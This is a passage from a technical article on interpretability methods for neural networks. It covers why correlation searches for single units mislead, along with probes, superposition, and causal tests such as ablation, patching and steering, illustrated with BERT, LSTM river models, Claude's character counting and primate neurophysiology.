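Many other units behaved in the same way, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four sources. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for units, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. However, they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, which combine all the units with random weights. A clear theme among a unit's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the unit is more meaningful than a random direction.

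Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, each source covers a different narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could tell from the activations which source a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so a unit's top sentences tend to be similar to each other, whatever the unit responds to in general. Third, people see patterns that are not there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

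Reading only the top ten sentences is a form of recall, but another of their experiments suggests that a score based on all the sentences would not avoid the problem. They sorted all the sentences from a source by a unit's activation, divided them into five groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources. The test is strict, and random variation could make a real trend fail in one source, so the drop probably overstates how much the units' behaviour changed. Still, 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, so some relationships did hold across all four.

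Later studies found milder versions of the same problem. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activated an SAE feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features that had scored as highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found most of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, so bad writing does not explain most of the failures. Most features did well, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, because they were too rarely active or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The real share of unreliable features could therefore be higher.

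The choice of data can also change which units a search finds. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained sparse probes on three sets of questions to detect false answers from Google's Gemma 3 4B language model. The probes selected 10 units for general trivia, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for web searches. The trivia and biomedical selections shared 4 units, the trivia and web-search selections shared 1, and the biomedical and web-search selections shared none. The probes still predicted false answers better than chance on every set.

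The different sets of questions may still share a mechanism. Of the 22 selected units, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with some unit that the probe had not selected, and a sparse probe picks more or less arbitrarily among near-duplicates. Resampling the same questions also changed the selection considerably. Four shared units out of 348,160 is far more than would be expected by chance. But the results do rule out calling any one of these units *the* hallucination neuron.

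Some results suggest that a label can hold across different kinds of input. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token. The prompts that activated them came from at least two kinds of text, which makes a consistent label more credible, though the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports that SAE features trained only on text activations also responded to images of the same concept. Moving from text to images is a much larger change than switching from Quora to Wikipedia, but the paper calls the observation very preliminary.

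More data from the same source makes a score more precise but doesn't solve this problem. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derive bounds on the difference between a label's score on a sample and its true score. With 1,000 candidate labels and 10,000 inputs, their formula gives a 95% probability that every label's measured accuracy is within 0.023 of its true value. IoU counts only inputs where the unit is active or the concept is present, and with just 100 of these, the margin is 0.23.

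Yan and colleagues also recommend resampling the inputs many times and reporting the set of labels that score highest, rather than just one. Both methods assume that the inputs are a random sample of the cases the researcher cares about. In their example, a unit in a chest X-ray model is labeled as detecting lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If most patients with opaque lungs come from that hospital, a larger sample of the same X-rays will only make the wrong label look more certain.

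### Varying one quantity at a time

Designed stimuli can distinguish labels that natural data cannot. The researcher changes one quantity while holding fixed the quantities that usually vary with it. For example, if a hospital's marking usually appears on X-rays that show lung opacity, the researcher can add the marking to an X-ray of healthy lungs. If the unit becomes active, "lung opacity" is the wrong label.

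The logic is clearest with two rival causes. Four simple rules could describe a unit that is active on cold, snowy days and inactive on warm days without snow:

| The unit responds to | Cold, snow | Cold, no snow | Warm, snow | Warm, no snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Cold | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Snow and cold together | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
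| Either snow or cold | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |

All four rules agree in the first and last columns, and a natural record may contain few other cases. Each rule has a different pattern across the middle columns. A researcher can produce those cases by feeding the river network a cold winter with no precipitation and a snowy winter that ends in a sudden warm day, before the snow has had time to melt.

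If the natural record contains some warm days with snow, a regression or a partial correlation can in principle separate the two causes, but it needs far more data. When snow and cold correlate at $\rho$, the variance of each estimated effect is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were independent. This factor is about 10 at $\rho=0.95$ and about 50 at $\rho=0.99$. At $\rho=1$, no amount of data can separate the effects. A design that combines every level of snow with every level of cold makes $\rho$ zero.

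Linguists use the same approach. In most sentences, the subject of a verb is also the nearest noun, so a unit that tracks the number of the nearest noun looks like one that tracks the number of the subject. "The keys to the cabinet are" distinguishes the two, because the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) cites tests of this kind with distracting nouns, as well as BLiMP, a larger collection of minimally different sentence pairs that covers a wide range of grammar. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how AI models train, argues more generally that researchers should test an interpretation on inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the competing shortcuts.

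It is often hard to change only one thing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this difficulty for altered images, which should ideally differ from the originals in a single concept, such as a smile. A barely visible change to the pixels can alter a network's output without changing any concept a person would recognise.

Sometimes it is impossible, even in principle, to change one variable while holding all the others fixed. The total area of the dots in a picture is their number times their average size, so an experimenter who increases the number must also change the average size or the total area. Nasr and colleagues therefore used several styles of dot image in their search for number units.

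Designed inputs can also be too narrow. If a unit responds to all cats and a researcher tests the label "black cat" only on generated pictures of black cats and of unrelated objects, the label will look perfect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that tests based only on generated inputs tend to favour labels that are too specific. The test inputs should include near misses, such as white cats and black dogs. For a snow cell, near misses would include frost without snow, heavy rain just above freezing, and a deep snowpack in late spring.

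## Variables spread across many units

Well-designed inputs can correct the label of a unit that a search has already found, but they do not help when no single unit represents the variable. A network can encode snow depth quite precisely in a pattern across hundreds of units, even if no single unit correlates with it strongly enough for a researcher to notice.

### A thousand weak units

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each of which correlates with snow depth at only 0.1. With snow depth $z$ and all activations scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the activation of unit $i$ is

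$$
a_i=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e_i ,
$$

where $\rho=0.1$ and $e_i$ is everything else that moves the unit. Here $e_i$ counts as noise, with a variance of 1 and no correlation with snow. Snow explains $\rho^2$, or 1%, of each unit's variance.

All the units are equally informative, so the best linear probe simply averages them. The average of $N$ units still contains $\rho z$, but much of the noise cancels. If the noise in any two units correlates at $c$, the average noise has a variance of $(1+(N-1)c)/N$, and the probe explains the following share of the variance in snow depth:

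$$
R^2=\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\dfrac{1+(N-1)c}{N}} .
$$

For 1,000 units with independent noise, this is $0.01/(0.01+0.00099)$, or about 0.91. If the noise in each pair of units has a correlation of just 0.01, the value drops to $0.01/(0.01+0.01088)$, or about 0.48.

| Units in the probe | $R^2$, independent noise | $R^2$, noise correlated at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
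| 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

With correlated noise, $R^2$ cannot rise much above 0.50, however many units the probe uses. A researcher could hardly tell which column applies from correlations between pairs of units, because each correlation has an uncertainty of 0.014 even with 5,000 independent time steps. In practice, the researcher can find out by fitting the probe and scoring it on new data.

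Shared noise lowers $R^2$ here because it moves the units in the same pattern as snow does. If snow instead raised half the units and lowered the other half, while the shared noise raised them all, the probe could subtract one half from the other. This would cancel the shared noise and bring $R^2$ back to 0.91.

These snow units would be easy to overlook in a correlation search. With 5,000 independent time steps, the best of 1,000 unrelated units typically reaches a correlation of 0.05. Nearly all the snow units would exceed that, but their correlations of about 0.1 would look negligible. If slow drift reduces the effective sample size to 50, the best unrelated unit typically reaches 0.46, and the snow units can't be distinguished from chance matches.

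This probe has 1,000 weights, so it can fit an unrelated variable by chance when the sample is small. With 5,000 independent observations, it would explain about 20% of the variance in such a variable on the data used to fit it, and with 50 it would explain all of it.

### Rotation and the privileged basis

A search can also miss a variable when there is no noise. Let one unit's activation be $(z+w)/\sqrt2$ and another's $(z-w)/\sqrt2$, where $w$ is independent of snow and has the same variance. Each unit correlates with snow at 0.71 and with $w$ just as strongly, so neither is a "snow cell". Yet adding the two activations and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives the exact snow depth. If a variable is spread evenly across $d$ units, and the layer's activations vary equally in all directions, each unit correlates with the variable at $1/\sqrt d$. For the 768 units of a BERT layer, that is 0.036, although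 a probe could recover the variable perfectly.

Whether single units deserve any special attention depends on what the network does with them. Suppose the next step multiplies the activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. A researcher could rotate the activations with a matrix $Q$ and adjust the weights to compensate:

$$
(WQ^{\top})(Qh)=Wh .
$$

The network's output would be the same for every input, but each unit would be a mixture of the old ones and would have different correlations. A ranking of units in such a layer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

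An element-wise nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately, removes this freedom. ReLU, a common example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the activations $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2,0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives $(1,-1)$ rather than $(1,0)$, so the rotated network computes something different.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "privileged basis" for a layer whose individual units are given a special role by the architecture. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the units just after the nonlinearity in each feed-forward layer qualify. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, does not, so nothing in the architecture gives its individual units a meaning. The memory cells of an LSTM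 should also qualify, because the gates scale each cell separately. A privileged basis makes variables more likely to line up with individual units but doesn't guarantee it.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

A network cannot give every variable its own unit if it has fewer units than variables. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied very small networks, popularised the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other, a strategy it calls superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French".

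*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the simple case of three colours in two dimensions as an illustration. Red has the direction $(1,0)$, and green and blue lie 120 degrees to either side, at $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. Projecting the activations onto a colour's direction gives the reading for that colour. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the result is perfect. If red and green are both present, each has a reading of only 0.5. This interference does little damage if the colours rarely occur together.

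Both units in this example are polysemantic. The first rises for red and falls for green and blue, while the second separates green from blue. Units in larger networks can mix features that are less closely related. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. A unit that responds equally to four independent features that vary equally will have a correlation of only 0.5 with each, even without noise. A researcher may then dismiss the unit, or name it after whichever of the four was the target.

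*From Approximation to Emergence* says that rare features are the most likely to share units because they are seldom active at the same time, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. A search would then be least reliable for variables that matter only occasionally. But the evidence comes largely from toy models, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

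Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for this kind of spreading in seven Pythia language models. In the early layers, many units responded to many unrelated word sequences. No single unit identified the phrase "social security", but a small combination did. Some units in the middle layers seemed to respond to just one broad property, such as text being Python code. The researchers did not call these units monosemantic, because nobody can check a unit against every possible feature. If the pattern holds more widely, a search could work well in one layer of a network and fail in another.

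### Soil moisture and snow in 64 memory cells

Neural networks that model rivers show what a probe adds to a search of single cells. Kratzert and colleagues had compared the snow cell and its neighbours, one at a time, with stores of water. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), a team that included Kratzert, argued in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* that an LSTM has no reason to keep each store in a single cell. They thought dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, probably encourages the LSTM to spread information across cells.

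Lees and colleagues trained one LSTM with 64 memory cells to predict discharge in 669 catchments across Great Britain. Its inputs were a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water the land and its plants would lose to the air if water were plentiful), along with 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil type. The inputs did not include soil moisture or snow depth. The researchers took these from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction that calculates them from past weather, and fitted five probes, one for snow depth and one for soil moisture at each of four depths. Each probe used the same weights $\beta$ in every catchment.

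The probes were elastic-net regressions, which minimise

$$
\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t}(c_t^{\top}\beta-s_t)^2+\alpha\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1+\frac{\alpha(1-\lambda)}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 ,
$$

where $c_t$ lists the 64 cell values, $s_t$ is the target and $n$ the number of observations. The first penalty, on the absolute sizes of the weights, pushes uninformative weights to zero. The second, on their squares, shares the weight among cells that largely duplicate each other. Lees and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.15.

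Their abstract reports $R^2$ above 0.8, but the values are correlation coefficients. For soil moisture, the median correlation across catchments ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 over four depths. Squaring the four medians gives 0.72, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.59, so only one exceeds 0.8. For snow, the median correlation over 33 snowy catchments was 0.84, which corresponds to 71% of the variance, not the 84% the paper states. These are still strong results for variables that the network was never given.

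A correlation also doesn't measure errors in the average level. The linear soil probes tracked fluctuations well but predicted values close to the national average even in unusually wet or dry catchments. A small nonlinear probe made much smaller errors in the average level, so the cells contain information about it that the linear probes missed.

Lees and colleagues ran two controls for soil moisture. In one, they paired the cells for one catchment with the soil moisture of another. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days. They refitted the probes each time, and the original scores in these experiments differ slightly from those in the main results:

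| Soil depth | Main result | Original in control experiments | Another catchment's cells | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Cells from the wrong catchment kept a surprisingly large share of the original score, roughly two-thirds in terms of squared correlations. Much of what the probe picks up is therefore weather that large parts of Britain share, and only the rest is specific to the catchment. The scores fell a long way under the half-year shift in time, which suggests that the season was not their main source. A smooth yearly cycle shifted by half a year is the same cycle upside down, so a refitted probe that relied on the season alone could have reversed its weights and kept its score.

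Neither control shows that training was necessary. ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture from the weather, and the LSTM receives much of the same weather data, so even 64 untrained cells might predict soil moisture fairly well. Lees and colleagues got similar results when they retrained the network from other random starting weights, but this doesn't show how well an untrained network would do.

Their snow probe shows that a probe can also easily miss a variable. When they fitted it to all 669 catchments, every weight came out as zero. When they fitted it to the 33 snowy ones, with the same LSTM, it reached the correlation of 0.84. The first fit failed because the penalty, with these settings, makes all the weights zero unless some cell's covariance with the scaled target exceeds $\alpha\lambda=0.15$, and including catchments with hardly any snow lowers the covariance. This probe would also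 find nothing in the thousand weak units, since each has a covariance of 0.1 with snow, even though an ordinary average of the units explains 91% of the variance.

One of the two largest weights in the successful snow probe was on cell 48, which varied in winter and hardly at all in summer, so this network may also have something like a snow cell. The paper does not compare the probe's score with that of cell 48 alone, so it is unclear how much the other 63 cells contribute. The paper also argues that these states must be useful to the network, because training shaped them to reduce errors in discharge. That is plausible for the cells as a whole, but it doesn't follow that the network uses the particular combination the probe reads.

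### A count that lies on a curve

A probe can predict a variable accurately and still mislead researchers about how a network represents it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe predicted the character count in a line almost perfectly, although the model represents the count along a curve in six dimensions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues began with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They did not know to separate the current count from the line width, and did not expect the model to represent the width only at newlines. A set of sparse features helped them, as did artificial text that they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

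They give two reasons why a curve might suit the model better than a straight line. The first is resolution. To space 150 counts along a line far enough apart that noise doesn't blur neighbouring counts together, the model would need some very large activations, which transformers handle badly. On a curve through several dimensions, the counts can be far enough apart while all having similar magnitudes.

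The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number, the attention mechanism could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with no threshold at the end of the line. With curves, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then closest when the line is nearly full. A single head would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

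The model also uses many components to calculate the count. Five heads in its first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head contributes nearly a straight line, and the curve appears only when these contributions are added together.

The interventions on this subspace, described earlier, are much better evidence that the model uses it than the probe's score is. Gurnee and colleagues note that removing a subspace can also remove unrelated features that share it through superposition. They considered this less of a risk here because the count is active almost everywhere in the text, so other features are less likely to share its subspace.

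The 2015 finding of a line-length cell could still be correct. An LSTM that reads one character at a time can count by changing a cell slightly at each step, whereas Claude receives tokens of different lengths and has to add up those lengths. But finding one such cell didn't show that the older network kept its count only there.

Open models seem to have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to seven models and found peak $R^2$ values from 0.363 for GPT-2 to 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B. It also looked for the SAE features whose average activation varied most across positions, a measure that can detect a hill-shaped response wherever it peaks. Many of these features had such responses, including one in Llama 3.1 8B that peaked near character 62. In each of the three models with SAEs, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line.

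All the lines in this test were up to 150 characters long, so a probe for the number of characters used would work nearly as well for the number remaining. A model's probe score is also a poor guide to how well it uses the position. Pythia-160m had a probe $R^2$ of 0.744 and predicted 36% of newlines correctly, while the larger Pythia-410m had an $R^2$ of 0.724 and predicted 64%.

### Direction of motion in video models

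In some video models, single units look informative about motion, but a few directions in activation space are not enough to control it. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of networks that learn from video by filling in hidden parts. They generated short videos of a ball rolling at a known speed in one of eight directions. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

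At that depth, most units in the feed-forward layers of V-JEPA 2 responded to direction. The researchers fitted each unit's activation as

$$
a=\beta_0+\beta_{\cos}\cos\theta+\beta_{\sin}\sin\theta+\varepsilon ,
$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of motion. The preferred directions of the units covered the full circle. A search that correlated units with the angle itself would have handled them very unevenly. If angles run from −180 to 180 degrees and are equally common, a unit that follows $\cos\theta$ has a correlation of zero with the angle, while one that follows $\sin\theta$ reaches 0.78. Either way, there would be many candidates for the name "direction neuron". Changing activations only within the circle that these units form did not steer direction effectively.

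To find out how many dimensions carry information about direction, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used and trained another on what was left, repeating this until new probes could barely predict direction. Each probe predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, so it uses two dimensions. They then steered the layer 8 activations by setting the values along the selected probes' dimensions so that all of those probes would predict 90 degrees, leaving the other dimensions unchanged.

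A separate probe, trained on 103 videos not used to fit the steering probes, measured the result. Before steering, its readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target, as expected when the balls roll in all directions. Steering with 1 to 5 probes left an error above 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees. The measuring probe's own error in reading the true direction of unaltered videos was 4.9 degrees.

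Saying that a variable needs dozens of dimensions is a stronger claim than saying it needs many units. In the example with 1,000 units, snow varies along a single direction, which raises all the units together. Once a researcher removes that direction, a second probe can't detect snow. In practice, a probe fitted to limited data only approximates the right direction, so removing the direction it finds leaves some of the variable for the next probe to detect. Joseph and colleagues fitted their steering probes to 240 videos with 1,024 activations each, so they may well have counted too many dimensions. Their estimates for layer 8 also range from 50 dimensions in the steering experiment to 136 in another analysis.

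The more important limitation is that the experiment measured the outcome with a probe. It shows that steering changed what another linear probe would find, but it doesn't show that steering changed what V-JEPA 2 predicted about the video. A probe that draws on many redundant dimensions will hardly respond to a change in a few of them, whether or not the network itself would. Joseph and colleagues also caution that other kinds of video model, such as diffusion models, may represent motion differently.

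### Ranking units with a probe

Researchers often use a probe to search for units by ranking them according to the size of their weights. This ranking can be misleading even when the probe is perfect. Let one unit's activation be $z+n$ and another's $n$, where $z$ is snow depth and $n$ is independent noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives the exact snow depth, so the probe gives both units weights of the same size. But the second unit contains no information about snow depth and helps only by cancelling the noise. A correlation search would correctly rank it last.

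The penalty also affects the ranking. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used an elastic-net probe and reported that some word classes, such as verbs, involve many neurons, while others, such as interjections, involve only a few. Part of this difference can come from how the penalty divides weight among similar units.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the usual way of checking a ranking of units is also unreliable. Researchers ranked units with a probe, then retrained the same probe on the top few and treated its accuracy as a measure of the ranking, but a strong probe can be accurate even when the ranking is bad. They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT with 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, comparing a linear probe with a Gaussian one,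 which assumes that activations follow a bell-shaped distribution.

Only about half the cases had the expected order, with every ranking beating a random order and every random order beating the reversed rankings. In the others, one probe with a random or even reversed ranking did better than the other probe with its supposedly best ranking. Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising which words had which labels. Antverg and Belinkov detected this by giving words random labels and checking how well the probe could learn them.

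Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with sparse probes, which use at most $k$ units. For small $k$, their algorithm can prove that no other set of $k$ units would fit the training data better, which rules out a poor ranking as the cause of a low score. They tested more than 100 features and found that larger Pythia models needed fewer units per feature on average, though individual features varied a lot. Some features gained a dedicated unit as the models grew, while others split into more specific features or did not change.

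A sparse probe is a good way to find out whether a few units are enough, but a low score could mean either that the layer barely represents the variable or that it spreads the variable across many units. With 10 of the 1,000 weak units, the probe would explain 9% of the variance in snow depth, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer barely represents snow. Scores for a wide range of $k$, the number of units the probe uses, would distinguish the two cases. The best set of units also may not be unique, as the near-duplicates of the hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B showed.

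Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues also suggest that a sparse probe is more reliable evidence that the network uses a feature, because the probe has little capacity to memorise. Less memorising makes it more likely that the information is in the units, but doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

Antverg and Belinkov tested more directly whether BERT uses the ranked units, by changing their activations and recording which word it predicted. They moved each unit's activation towards its average for the new value of the attribute, with larger steps for higher-ranked units. A change of tense succeeded if BERT predicted the same verb in another tense. The Gaussian ranking had been the best at choosing small sets of units for a probe, but it usually did worst here. For English tense in layer 2, it needed 150 units to produce the intended change in 26% of predictions. A much simpler ranking,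 by the difference between a unit's average activations for the different values, needed 30 units to reach 38%.

This is good evidence that the best units for a probe are not always the best for changing the output, but weaker evidence that the simpler ranking finds the units BERT normally relies on. The simpler ranking was bound to produce larger changes because it chose the units with the largest differences between their averages, and the intervention moved each unit in proportion to that difference. When Antverg and Belinkov set units to zero instead, the rankings hardly differed, and in most cases they could remove about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 without affecting the predictions.

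## How causal tests of a unit work and where they mislead

The experiments on BERT showed that the units that work best in a probe can be a poor choice for changing a network's output. A correlation search can go wrong in a similar way, even in a network of three units, which is small enough to check by hand.

### A snow cell that does nothing

Let $z$ be snow depth and $e$ some unrelated quantity. The two are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network has to output the snow depth, and it computes

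$$
h_1=z,\qquad h_2=z+e,\qquad h_3=e,\qquad y=h_2-h_3=z .
$$

The output is correct on every input. Unit $h_1$ correlates perfectly with snow, so a correlation search would identify it as the snow cell. But no later part of the network uses $h_1$, so setting it to zero doesn't change the output.

Unit $h_3$ has zero correlation with snow, so the search would rank it last. Yet setting $h_3$ to zero changes the output to $z+e$ and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, the same as always predicting the average. Unit $h_2$ correlates with snow at 0.71. Setting it to zero leaves an output of $-e$, which is unrelated to snow, and gives an error of 2. Setting both units to zero gives an error of 1, so the effects of single ablations can't simply be added.

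A probe can give a unit like $h_3$ a large weight just because it cancels noise, as the earlier example of ranking units with a probe showed. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings, where researchers often read a decoder's weights as a map of the signal. In one of the paper's examples, one channel correlates with the experimental condition at 0.83 and the other at 0.04, but the best decoder gives the second channel twice the weight.

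Their remedy is to convert the decoder's weights $w$ into an activation pattern $a$, which describes how strongly the decoded signal $\hat s$ is present in each channel. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels, then for a single signal

$$
a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)} .
$$

In the three-unit network, the output weights are $(0,1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,1,0)$. Only $h_2$ both contains snow and affects the output.

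Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who relies on decoder weights and cuts the wrong part of the brain. Their warning is fair, but relying on activation patterns could lead to the same mistake. In the three-unit network, the pattern would lead the surgeon to spare $h_1$, which does nothing, and remove $h_3$, which the output needs. The weights are the better guide here only because they are the network's own, whereas a probe's weights describe a decoder that the researcher built.

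### The main interventions

Nobody can read off the effect of a unit so easily when many nonlinear layers separate it from the output, so researchers change its value and run the rest of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a network as a set of mechanisms, each of which computes one variable from others. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, and a soft intervention replaces it with a different function. The usual methods change the unit's value in different ways, so they answer different questions:

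- Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on anything the unit supplies, including a constant amount.
- Mean ablation leaves the constant amount in place and tests whether the unit's variation matters.
- Resample ablation, which uses the unit's value on a random other input, tests whether the output depends on the unit having the right value for this particular input.
- Activation patching from an input that differs in a known way, such as a winter with more snow, tests whether the unit carries that difference to the output.
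- Holding the unit fixed at a series of values traces how the output depends on it over a whole range.
- Steering tests whether adding to the unit's value, or to many units at once, pushes the output in a predictable way.

If a unit with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ feeds a linear output with weight $w$, the mean squared change in the output is $w^2(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$ for zero ablation, $w^2\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2w^2\sigma^2$ for resampling. For a unit with a weight of 1, a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, zero ablation gives 101 and mean ablation gives 1. Almost all of the unit's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore comes from its mean, which is the same for every input.

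In the three-unit network every mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation agree. The other interventions do not:

| Unit | Correlation with snow | Error after zero or mean ablation | Error after resampling | Output change when patched from a winter with snow higher by 1 | Output change when steered by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.71 | 2 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

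For the patching column, we assume that the two winters differ only in snow and have the same value of $e$. Patching shows that $h_2$ carries information about snow to the output and $h_3$ does not, which ablation alone could not show. In steering, adding to $h_3$ reliably lowers the predicted snow depth, so someone could use $h_3$ to control the prediction even though it contains no information about snow.

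### Matched controls

According to the formulas for the damage, ablating a unit with twice the standard deviation does four times as much damage, whether or not the unit tracks snow. A large ablation effect is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers usually compare it with the effect of ablating other units, chosen at random from those in the same layer with similar means, variances and output weights. If they ablate ten candidate units together, each control should also be a set of ten.

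In a purely linear network, matched units would all do the same total damage, so the total could never support a label, but the pattern of damage still could. Fixing a true snow cell at its value for bare ground should worsen the forecast of the spring melt after a snowy winter but not the forecast for August. Fixing matched controls should not produce this pattern.

Steering also needs controls for strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* To steer a model towards a concept such as Paris, they took its average activations on sentences about Paris, subtracted the average on neutral sentences, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations on neutral prompts. A concept passed only if its direction raised the probability of its own words relative to those of a control concept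 such as Tokyo, the control's direction did the reverse, and random directions had no such effect.

Wu and colleagues also scaled every push to a fixed fraction of the size of the model's activations. With unscaled pushes and a simple measure of success, steering seemed to work better in larger models, like an ability that emerges with scale. Correcting any one of several choices removed the trend. In the five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of concepts passed the stricter test, with no significant trend with size, although they could not rule out a moderate one.

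The effect also rose with strength up to a point, then fell as stronger pushes damaged the output in general. Comparing directions at a single strength can therefore make a good one look useless.

### Silencing neurons that predict a decision

Physiologists have found the same gap between correlation and use in animals. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained rhesus macaques to judge which way a pattern was moving. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fired as though they were accumulating evidence, and fluctuations in their firing correlated strongly with the animal's choice, so LIP was an obvious candidate for where the decision happens. But when the researchers temporarily silenced neurons in LIP with a drug, the monkeys' decisions did not measurably change. *Dr Alex Huk publishes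 in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' university, UT Austin, suggests that such signals may reflect secondary processes rather than the computation of the decision.

Later evidence weakens that reading, though it was reasonable in 2016. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of four monkeys, and tracked the animals' behaviour trial by trial. Over the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80 to 100% for the other side.

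The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by 500, even though recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug repeatedly, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. An average over whole sessions could easily have hidden the effect.

Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant neurons, so that the rest of the brain compensated quickly. They also point out that the earlier experiment used conspicuous moving elements, which may have let the monkeys decide without accumulating evidence over time. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Still, the later result shows that the absence of an effect does not establish that a brain area plays no role. Inferring a role from the presence of an effect is also unsafe, because damage in one place can disturb healthy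 tissue elsewhere.

An artificial network with fixed weights cannot learn to compensate for an ablation over hundreds of trials, but its later layers can respond within a single run because they all receive the altered activations.

### Values the network never produces

Suppose a unit $h$ always lies between 4 and 6 and affects the output only through a later unit that computes $\max(0,\,2-h)$. The later unit is zero on every real input, so the output doesn't depend on $h$. Setting $h$ to zero raises the later unit to 2 and may severely distort the output, but this only shows how the network responds to a value $h$ never takes. Resampling avoids this mistake because any value taken from a real input lies between 4 and 6.

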